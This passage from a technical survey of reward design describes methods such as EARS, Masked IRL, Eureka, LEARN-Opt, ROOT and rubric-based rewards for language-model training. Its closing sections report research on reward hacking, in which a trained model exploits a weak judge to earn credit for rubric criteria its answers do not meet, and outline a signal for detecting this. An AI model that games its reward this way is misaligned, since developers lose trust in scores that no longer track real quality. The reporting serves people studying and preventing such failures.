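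The researchers then replaced the reference answers with a language model that judged each pair from a written description of the goal. They compared EARS with a language model that wrote a reward program directly from the same description. The descriptions were either ordinary, like one a careful person might write, or detailed. The detailed ones came from the code of the reference reward and included its exchange rates, for example that one more percentage point of critically ill people was as bad as the strictest lockdown.

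| Reference reward | Direct, ordinary description | EARS, ordinary description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, strictness, stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: patient's health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Driving: speed, safe gaps, comfort | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
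| Driving: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A more detailed description often failed to help the model that wrote rewards directly. Its score fell in three of these five rows, though each score averages only three runs and some varied widely. The other pandemic reward also penalised tightening the rules while few people were infected. On that reward, EARS reached 0.32 with the detailed description, while direct writing did not produce an aligned reward even with the exchange rates spelled out. Judging which of two outcomes fits a description may be easier for a model than writing a whole formula that fits it.

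EARS clearly did worse on the safe-gap driving task with an ordinary description. The goal in that description was a "sweet spot" between speed, comfort and safe distances, but the reference reward gave distances only a tenth of the weight of the other two. A judge who followed the description literally could easily have disagreed with the reference, and the person who wrote the description might well have agreed with the judge. The low score may therefore partly reflect an odd reference.

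In the language-only version, a person supplies only the description, and language models choose the features and answer the questions. The researchers have not yet tried it with human judges. Because EARS draws each feature separately, it can also produce impossible outcomes, such as full intensive care wards in a country with no infections, which people may struggle to compare. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes an earlier method that also uses questions about invented behaviour, but generates that behaviour with a learned model of how the world responds. This should keep the questions more realistic, but it requires data on those responses.

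The researchers also didn't train any agents on the EARS rewards, so the scores don't measure how well those rewards work when an agent optimises them.

### Masked IRL

A demonstration contains many accidental details. If the user happened to walk in the rain on most of the days in their diary, a flexible reward model may learn to reward rain. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses the person's instruction to determine which details the reward model should ignore.

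Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. At each moment it receives 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the objects and the person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. This list of marks is the *mask*. A neural network then learns a reward from the demonstrations and the instruction, using the maximum-entropy formula with an extra penalty:

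total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The program calculates the penalty by adding random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measuring how much the reward changes. The setting λ (lambda) controls how strongly training discourages these changes.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then one mistake by the language model permanently removes information. In simulation, deletion did poorly when a language model made the masks, while the penalty still improved on a model that used the instruction without a mask. The unmasked model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the model trained with the penalty to reach similar accuracy.

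When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest route between the same two points. A detour around the laptop suggests that the user meant the laptop. The model recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time. With vague instructions, 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant. Clarifying the instructions first raised this to 71%, close to the 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

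The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 different preferences. They used each learned reward to pick a movement and measured its *regret*, the true reward lost by not picking the best available movement. Regret was 45% lower with the language model's masks than with no mask, and 59% lower with perfect masks. Masked IRL still depends heavily on people, since two experts moved the arm by hand for all of these demonstrations and somebody had to decide which 19 numbers the robot would receive.

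### GIFT

A reward that works where the robot learned it may fail when new objects turn up. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The next class has modelling clay, which was not in the data used to learn the reward. An image model rates a dish scrubber as more similar to the paintbrush than the clay is, and a model that compares words gives the highest similarity to a toothbrush.

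GIFT first gives a language model some demonstrations and some movements the person did not prefer, such as the shortest route in the same scene. It prompts the model to infer an intention that would explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the learned reward stays the same, and the language model classifies the object as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. The program treats a relevant object as the matching object from training, so clay might count as a paintbrush, and treats an irrelevant object as a distraction.

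Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, using each reward to pick the better of two movements. GIFT was 20% better than the next best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer. It was 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill, where the intention mattered less. One of the other methods used the same language model to match objects without a stated intention. It missed many relevant objects, so the gain came partly from the intention and not just from the model's general knowledge.

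A fitness app could use the same idea when a user who always walked takes up swimming. If the app infers that the user wants endurance, it can count pool lengths as it counted steps, but if it infers that they want time outdoors, swimming in an indoor pool shouldn't count. A record of walks in the park is consistent with both goals. GIFT doesn't measure its confidence or ask the user to clarify, so it would pick one goal and continue without checking.

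### When the list lacks a feature

Like hand-picked weights, learned weights can't make up for a missing feature, and leaving a feature out also distorts the weights learned for the others.

Suppose a user with a bad knee values an extra hour of sleep at 0.5 and a thousand steps at 0.3, but loses 1 whenever a walk is hilly. The app has no feature for hills, and every walk it has asked about happened to be hilly. Three thousand steps on a hill are worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 to this user, so they choose an hour of sleep over the walk about 65% of the time. If the app already has the right weight for sleep, it can match these answers only by setting the weight on steps, w, so that

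0.5 − 3w = 0.6

This makes w about −0.03. The app now rates a flat walk as slightly worse than no walk, although the user would value it at 0.9. Asking more questions about hilly walks only increases the app's confidence in the wrong weight.

EARS cannot discover that hills matter, because hills are not on its feature list and the outcomes it imagines contain only listed features. It also drops any objective it has no way to measure, such as avoiding knee pain, even if the language models thought of it. Christiano's contractors watched video, so they could react to anything on the screen, and the network could in principle learn it from the picture. Masked IRL can build new features from its 19 input numbers, but none of those numbers represents a cat on the table. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, training pushes the reward to ignore the laptop too.

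*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that any finite list leaves out some possible rewards. Its method lets a person teach a missing feature separately, before the robot learns how much weight to give it. For instance, someone could first show the app which routes are hard on the knee, then answer questions about walks. The method also works while the robot is in use, so a person who steps in to correct it can focus on teaching the missing feature.

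*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that learns a reward without a fixed list of features. Its example is a factory robot that helps build chairs and may lack features for a chair's orientation or the way its legs attach. If a worker's corrections match none of the features the robot knows, interpreting them through those features would teach it the wrong reward. The method gives up the main advantage of a short list, which is that a few answers are enough to set the weights.

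## Language models that write reward functions and their own success measures

In EARS, a language model writes the features and comparisons set their weights. A language model can also write the whole reward function as a program, including the features, their form and their weights. Systems that do this usually run a loop:

1. A language model reads the stated goal and a description of what the learner can measure, then writes several candidate reward programs.
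2. A reinforcement learner trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The system scores the policies and summarises how training went.
4. The language model reads the summary, revises the best program, and the loop repeats.

This is two-level optimisation, with a language model proposing changes to the reward, as at YouTube. The third step is the hardest to do without a hand-written metric. YouTube could score the results with its existing business metrics, but there is no equivalent for a robot told to trot. If an engineer writes a score for trotting, the method still depends on a hand-written metric, which now tests the reward instead of defining it.

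### Eureka and its fitness function

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the loop that most later systems copy or compete with. GPT-4 receives the task in words, along with the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the learner can observe. In each round it writes 16 reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program and scores the policy with a *fitness function*, F, which measures how well it does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of the values of F and each reward term at several points during training. If one term never changed, GPT-4 can rescale or drop it. After five rounds, Eureka keeps the program with the highest F. The researchers ran this search five times per task, for a total of up to 400 reward programs, far too many to try on the users of a fitness app.

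In one Eureka example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. An early version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it rewarded the hand for letting go. A revision replaced this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows. The revised program also has a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which subtracts 0.2 just above a speed of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 1.5. The penalty therefore gets smaller as the object spins faster, although its name in the code sounds sensible. Not every line has to make sense, because Eureka selects programs by their F scores.

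Eureka's rewards led to better policies than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot. On nine of those tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 was given only F, without the reward's separate terms. Eureka also did better when it started from an expert's reward than from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them.

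In every task, F came with the benchmark, so a person had written it. For opening a cabinet, F checks whether the door has moved past a set point, and for a running humanoid, it measures progress at each step. F determines which program is revised in each round and which is chosen at the end. The 83% figure also comes from comparing scores on F.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the success measure F may not match what people want, and many open-ended tasks have no F. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with written comments from a person watching the humanoid learn to run. This humanoid ran a little slower than the one with the best F, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it. It had a safer, steadier gait, which a measure of forward progress doesn't capture.

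### Text2Reward and the person watching

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from the same autumn, does not use F in its loop. It gives GPT-4 a one-sentence goal, a compact description of the objects in the simulator and some useful functions. The system then runs the reward code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on expert-written ones.

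After training, a person watches a video of the policy and says what is wrong with it. In one test, the instruction told a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to lie down but didn't say which way up. The first policy had the robot lying in the wrong orientation. A comment about its torso led to new reward code, and the next policy got the orientation right. On a task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft of the reward code was reasonable, but poor first drafts improved less. The researchers gave these comments themselves, seeing only the videos and learning curves, so the experiments don't show how well someone new to robotics would do.

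As with Christiano's contractors, someone has to keep watching as training goes on, and can only correct what shows up in the video.

### LEARN-Opt

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to design rewards without a fitness function or a human observer. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and a one-sentence objective, and does not read the simulator's source code.

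The *mapping* step turns the description into a list of what each number in the robot's observations and actions means. In the *generation* step, a language model uses this list to write eight reward programs, and any that fail simple tests go back for repair. The *execution* step trains a policy on each program, runs the policy, and records everything the robot observed and did in a table with named columns.

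LEARN-Opt then writes its own success measure. A language model reasons step by step about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement. It then writes one program that calculates the measurement from the table and another that ranks the candidates by it. The two programs form an *analyser*. LEARN-Opt makes three analysers this way. Each votes for the candidate it ranks highest, and the majority wins. The winning candidate and its scores go back to the language model, which writes eight variations, and the cycle runs five times.

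Suppose LEARN-Opt had the goal "improve my fitness" and a table with columns for resting heart rate, sleep and steps. One analyser might rank the candidates by the fall in heart rate and the other two by steps, so steps would win the vote. Voting can correct one analyser's mistake but not a misreading that all three share, which is likely enough when the same model writes all three from the same description.

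The descriptions also supply some of what a success measure needs. Cardenoso and Caarls compiled them from public documentation and the simulator's source code. The description for balancing a pole on a cart states that upright means an angle of zero, and the one for a small quadcopter lists its distance from the target among the observations. Writing a success measure from these descriptions is much easier than writing one for fitness.

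### The average run and the best run

The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks. They then trained new policies on every final reward, using four new random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training), and evaluated those policies. The default rewards come with the simulator.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
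|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Drawer: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

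The average run of each system did worse than the default reward on all five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks and did somewhat worse on the other two. Eureka ran here with eight programs per round instead of its original 16. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute its failure on the drawer task to source code that didn't fit the stated objective.

LEARN-Opt's analysers choose the winner within each run, but Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best of the ten runs using the measures in the table, which they had written themselves. The last step therefore still depends on a hand-written metric. The Ant's speed averaged 5.3 across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so picking the best of ten raises the result a lot even if the search itself adds nothing. A user with no metric could expect only the average result, unless they watched all ten policies or found some other way to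 choose.

The comparison between the two systems is still fair, since both got ten tries and went through the same final selection, but the comparison with the default reward is less fair because that reward got only one try. The researchers also used their own measures to choose the number of analysers. They settled on three, with one measurement each, after checking how often the vote agreed with those measures on three of the five tasks.

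Another version of LEARN-Opt used the hand-written measures throughout. The best runs changed little, but the Ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the spread between runs fell from 2.5 to 0.4. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Pole balancing got slightly worse, and the other two tasks barely changed. On the tasks where it helped, the hand-written measure mostly made a good result more reliable, which matters to anyone who can do only one run.

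### ROOT

A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, and a reward for forward motion will still give it a high score. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) therefore guides the search for a reward function with a model that watches videos of the trained robot.

ROOT stores every attempt in a tree, including the failures. Each entry contains the reward program, the trained policy, the reason for the latest change, the training statistics and a written account of the video. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet plans the next attempt in three roles. The first proposes returning to an earlier attempt and making a particular change, the second criticises the proposal, and the third decides on the plan. Claude then writes the new program, a learner trains a fresh policy on it, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the video with the requested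 behaviour. If a change spoils the trot, the search can return to the previous version and try a different change. At the end, ROOT returns the policy whose written account best fits the request.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five earlier systems, including Eureka and Text2Reward, on seven tasks. Three video-reading models rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5, which gave an alignment score. The researchers also calculated a performance score from the simulator's data. For the trot and the pace, this is the product of scores for staying upright, keeping to the set speed, timing the feet correctly and moving smoothly. For the last two tasks, it is forward speed multiplied by survival.

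| Task | Alignment, ROOT | Alignment, best rival | Performance, ROOT | Performance, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog: trot | 4.67 | 4.67 | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| Robot dog: pace | 4.50 | 4.56 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| Robot dog: canter | 3.61 | 3.50 | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Ant: crawl sideways like a crab | 4.44 | 3.67 | 47.7% | 65.2% |
| Ant: creep like a spider | 3.89 | 3.89 | 35.5% | 54.4% |
| One-legged hopper: hop fast | 3.56 | 3.56 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
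| Two-legged "cheetah": run fast | 4.33 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 7.08 |

ROOT's alignment score averaged 4.14, while the best single rival averaged 3.56. Different rivals did well on different tasks, and choosing the best one for each task would give an average of about 4.03. ROOT's advantage is mainly that it didn't do badly on any task.

Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V judged the videos without knowing which system had produced each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which guided the search, was not a judge, so the evaluation avoids the most obvious circularity. The judges may still share some of Gemini's blind spots, since they are the same kind of model and Gemma also comes from Google. ROOT also used its whole search to improve qualities that such a model can detect in a video, which most of its rivals did not do.

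A more serious problem is that the judges can give high alignment scores to trots with low measured accuracy. The rival that averaged 3.56 was Language to Rewards, an older system that fills in a template. The judges gave its trot 4.61, almost as much as ROOT's 4.67, although its accuracy was 9.8% and ROOT's was 86.8%. Another rival scored 3.94 for a trot with an accuracy of zero. The researchers conclude that the judges' scores alone can't establish correct coordination. If video models can't tell these trots apart, Gemini's comments during the search may have missed similar faults.

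People watched pairs of videos for the canter and the two Ant tasks and chose the one that better matched the description. They preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the comparisons, not counting ties. That is a small lead over rivals that included some very poor policies. On the canter, three of the five rivals had an accuracy below 20%.

ROOT also relied on hand-chosen details that a user who simply asked for a trot would not have supplied. For the trot and the pace, where its measured accuracy was highest, its instructions require every reward program to include terms for orientation, body height, time in the air, the timing of foot contacts and the sideways spacing of the feet. The task descriptions also state which legs should move together.

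The error ranges for ROOT come from repeated tests of one selected policy, not from repeated searches. LEARN-Opt's runs differed so much that a second ROOT search could plausibly give quite different results. However, the trotting policy worked on a real robot dog without further training, and it kept the dog's diagonal legs in step more consistently than the manufacturer's controller did.

### Which attempt to revise

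On the canter and the two Ant tasks, Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran ROOT without its memory of past attempts. The average alignment score fell from 3.98 to 2.80 and accuracy from 51% to 11%. Removing the video feedback as well lowered the score to 1.84 and accuracy to 2%. The researchers did not test the memory without the video, so it is unclear from this comparison which matters more.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, also search a tree of past attempts, but choose where to go next with a formula from game-playing programs. Each attempt gets a priority:

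priority = Q + λ × (√(2 log(n + 1) / m) + v)

Here Q is the score of the attempt and its descendants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, m is the number of visits to the attempt, and n is the number of visits to the one it came from. The square root is large for attempts that the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, comes from asking the language model how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

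Suppose n is 10. One attempt has the top score of 1 and 8 visits, and another has a score of 0.4 and 1 visit. Ignoring v, a λ of 0.5 gives them priorities of about 1.39 and 1.49, so the search picks the less-visited attempt. Once λ falls to 0.2, the priorities are about 1.15 and 0.84, and the search returns to the higher-scoring attempt.

Starting from the chosen attempt, the language model can change the reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow terms from other successful attempts, reason about the series of attempts that led to it, or try a deliberately different design. RF-Agent outperformed Eureka and other earlier systems on 17 simulated tasks. But as in Eureka, Q comes from a given fitness function, F. Gao and colleagues added v because early attempts at hard tasks often score near zero on F, which then gives the search no guidance.

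In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use a language model to write success tests. The language model breaks a household task into stages and writes a reward and a checkable success condition for each stage that needs learning. A video model reviews the trained robot, and the language model revises the code. Policies trained this way succeeded 93.7% of the time on average across four standard manipulation tasks, more often than policies trained with expert-designed rewards. Letting a language model write the condition for "the drawer is open" is fairly safe when the simulator reports the drawer's position.

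### Rewards for the order and manner of doing things

People often care how a machine does a job as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between apples and eggs, and to stay away from a stool while handling an egg.

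An ordinary reward can't favor alternating deliveries if the situation doesn't record what the robot delivered last, as with the person who alternates hard days and rest days. Qian and colleagues therefore have a language model write two rewards. One depends on the previous subtask, the situation and the next subtask, so it can express order. The other depends on the situation, the current subtask and the action, so it can apply the rule about the stool only when an egg is involved.

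The language model writes eight versions of each. The system discards programs that don't run or that refer to unavailable variables, trains policies on the rest, and keeps the policies that still complete the task. On the apples and eggs task, 62.5% of the policies it kept followed both instructions as well as possible, compared with none when using an ordinary one-level reward. In a kitchen simulation with a preferred order for chopping vegetables, 93% did, compared with 10% for the ordinary reward. An ordinary reward could in principle express the chopping order, but the language model had to work out from coordinates what the robot was chopping, and it usually got this wrong.

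Thirty people then rated videos from two of the simulations without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the chopping order 4.47 out of 5 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with ordinary ones. The two methods got similar ratings for a rule about avoiding hazards, which an ordinary reward can express.

This system uses its fitness function only for the final evaluation. It can do so because somebody has already written rewards for finishing the task and each subtask, and the language model only adds the user's preferences about the order of the subtasks and how they are done. A fitness app could use the same structure to require a rest day after a hard session, but it would still need another reward to measure whether the training was working.

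### Rewards from a single image

Reward programs need variables such as the angle of a joint or the position of a drawer. A simulator provides these exactly, but a camera in a real kitchen does not. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this makes reward code practical mainly in simulators and specially equipped settings. Elsewhere, the reward may have to be computed from camera images.

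The cheapest method compares the picture with the goal in words. A model called CLIP turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, known as *embeddings*, so that an image and a sentence that describes it get similar lists. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score progress as

Φ = 0.7 × similarity(current image, goal text) − 0.3 × similarity(current image, first image)

The second term rewards moving away from the starting scene. For a goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", scoring an image takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds if a larger model first describes the image in words.

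The researchers tested the score on six recorded episodes, each with images at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. It rose on 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, compared with 12 for the best method that used written descriptions. It was always higher for the last image than for the first, but it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. It did well on large visible changes, such as an opening drawer, and poorly on small ones, such as a robot pushing a peg into a hole. The peg was only about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP received.

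The formula also has a weakness, since a robot that knocks everything off the table moves far from the starting scene. In the training experiments, Φ supplemented a hand-written reward. Robots learned faster with Φ, but this doesn't show that they could have learned from it alone.

### Rewards from video

A video shows how a robot reached its current state, but models that read video tend to report progress that hasn't happened. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, described the task as "unfolding the shirt", and asked the model to assign a reward to each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so it rewarded any movement. They call this confirmation bias and trace it to training on human feedback, which makes models less likely to contradict a user's assumptions.

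Models trained specifically for this job can have a similar bias for a different reason. They are often trained on recordings of experts, with each frame labeled by the fraction of the time that has passed. These labels treat elapsed time as progress, which is usually about right for an expert but wrong for a robot that is stuck. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that such labels make models too optimistic about attempts that stall or go backwards. RoboReward, one of these trained models, also learns from recordings paired with the wrong instruction, which provide examples of failure without anyone having to film them.

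D&A addresses the bias by separating description from scoring. One call to a model lists the objects in the scene, relevant or not. A second call describes what the robot does with them, without being given the instruction, so it has no stated goal to assume the robot reached. A third call takes the description and the instruction, writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, and scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that criterion. Without the written criterion, this call often scored every moment zero or produced scores that rose in a straight line from 0 to 1. To save time, the system processes about eight frames and fills in the scores between them.

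On three tasks with real robot arms, training with D&A raised success rates by 95%, 15% and 45% over other reward models. In the first task, a competing method gave a high reward for picking up either an ice cream cone or a banana, although the robot was meant to pick up only one. D&A needs no training on robot data, so it can use any new model straight away. With GPT-6 Astra, it came first on three benchmarks of robot rewards, ahead of seven other methods, including some trained for the purpose.

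The description replaces the feature list used in other methods, and it can also leave things out. If it includes the robot putting the cup on the shelf but not the cup cracking, the scoring step can't account for the damage. The success criterion also depends on the model's interpretation of the instruction, as LEARN-Opt's measurements do. This is riskier for "tidy my room" than for "put the book in the box", for which most people would write the same criterion.

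A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good reward for training either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that a reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. A fitness app faces an earlier limit, because video doesn't show everything it would need to measure. A video model could already reward someone for finishing a set of squats with a straight back. But video can't show whether their endurance has improved since last month, so a model scoring "getting fitter" would be guessing from how the person looks.

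## Written criteria as rewards for open-ended tasks

Success at a goal such as "give good medical advice" can't be measured by a sensor or checked against a single right answer. One way to turn such a goal into a reward is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A judge model scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted total of the scores is the reward.

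In Silver and Sutton's terms this is still a prejudgement, because the judge model grades advice that no patient has followed. But the judgement is based on a written rubric, which people can read and dispute.

### Scoring an answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o read each question with a reference answer and wrote seven or eight criteria on average, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then gave each criterion a mark of 1 if the answer met it and 0 if not:

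reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm.

The table shows how two invented answers score on a slightly simplified version of this rubric. The short answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why. The long answer works through the formula, adds a general warning about correcting too fast, and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

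| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
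| Weighted total, out of 5.3 | | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The short answer scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. The long answer scores 0.55, although it recommends more than five times the safe dose.

During training, the policy writes 16 answers to each question. A method called *GRPO* then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If a group held only the two answers above, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if their rewards were 0 and 1. A small scoring error can therefore push training strongly in the wrong direction.

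Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. The model trained this way scored higher than one trained on a judge's marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

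### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, which has some 48,000 of them. A language model can write criteria much more cheaply, from the request alone or with a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model using each kind of criteria as the reward, then tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

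| What the training reward used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote from the request alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

With a reference answer, the language model did about as well as the physicians. But a reference answer already contains much of the expertise that the criteria need, and someone who says "improve my fitness" rarely has an example of a good fitness plan. Weighting the criteria by importance mattered less than might be expected. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

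A third approach starts from people's verdicts and works out which criteria would explain them. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, do this with fewer than 100 ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model reads the task description and some rated examples and proposes about 17 ways of scoring an answer, most of them single criteria. The system can add existing metrics from a bank of 48. It scores every rated answer on the most relevant candidates and puts those scores on a common scale. It then finds the weights w, with their squares adding up to 1, that maximise

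covariance(weighted total of the scores, human ratings)²

The solution weights each criterion in proportion to how strongly it varies with the ratings. If "includes rest days" has a correlation of 0.4 with people's ratings of fitness plans and "explains each exercise" has one of 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The system keeps the five criteria with the largest weights, fits them again, and drops any generated criterion that counts against an answer.

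Ryan and colleagues measured how well AutoMetrics ranks answers using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On product descriptions, AutoMetrics scored 0.38, while a judge model using the original instructions for human raters scored 0.27. Both scored lower on code suggestions, AutoMetrics at 0.15 and the judge model at 0.03. Accuracy stopped improving after about 80 ratings.

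They also used the learned criteria to improve the instructions of an airline customer-service agent. The agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the true success signal guided the changes. That 4-point difference is well within the margin of error. The criteria in this test came from the true success signal rather than from people's opinions, so the result doesn't show how well opinion-based criteria would guide an agent.

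Criteria fitted this way, like a surrogate index, reflect only the answers people saw, and with 80 ratings some of the correlations will be due to chance.

Shreya Shankar and colleagues found that people also revise their criteria as they grade, an effect known as *criteria drift*. Their system, EvalGen, which is the source of one of Ryan and colleagues' datasets, proposes criteria from a person's feedback and refines them as the person gives more. Someone rating fitness plans might reward ambition at first, then see a plan with seven hard sessions a week and begin to care about rest. The first ten ratings would then no longer reflect what this person wants, and a procedure that weights all 80 ratings equally would average the old standard with the new one. Asking the person to go back over the early plans would help, but it would take more of their time.

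### When the judge model is wrong

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers, either because the judge model credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the two problems separately.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. They did one run per subject with a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the judging.

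Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. According to the panel, the policy's answers lacked most of what they were newly earning credit for. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their gain, but held up until the end of training under the strong judge. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

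Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, the answer might recommend a weekly rest day when the criterion also required recommending eight hours of sleep. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left out or only implied, such as the reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted something merely related to the criterion, such as "listen to your body" in place of a rest day.

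The panel's members agreed with medical experts about as often as the strong training judge did, so some of the errors attributed to that judge may be the panel's. Requiring all three models to reject a credit reduces this problem but can't remove mistakes they share.

Running three large models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

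gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In the weak-judge runs it stopped closing around when the panel's score peaked, and in all four runs the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, though stopping doesn't correct what the policy has already learned.

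### When the rubric leaves something out

The second problem remained even with a better judge. The researchers compared answers from the model trained in the medical run with the strong judge against the original model's answers on 500 questions. A panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

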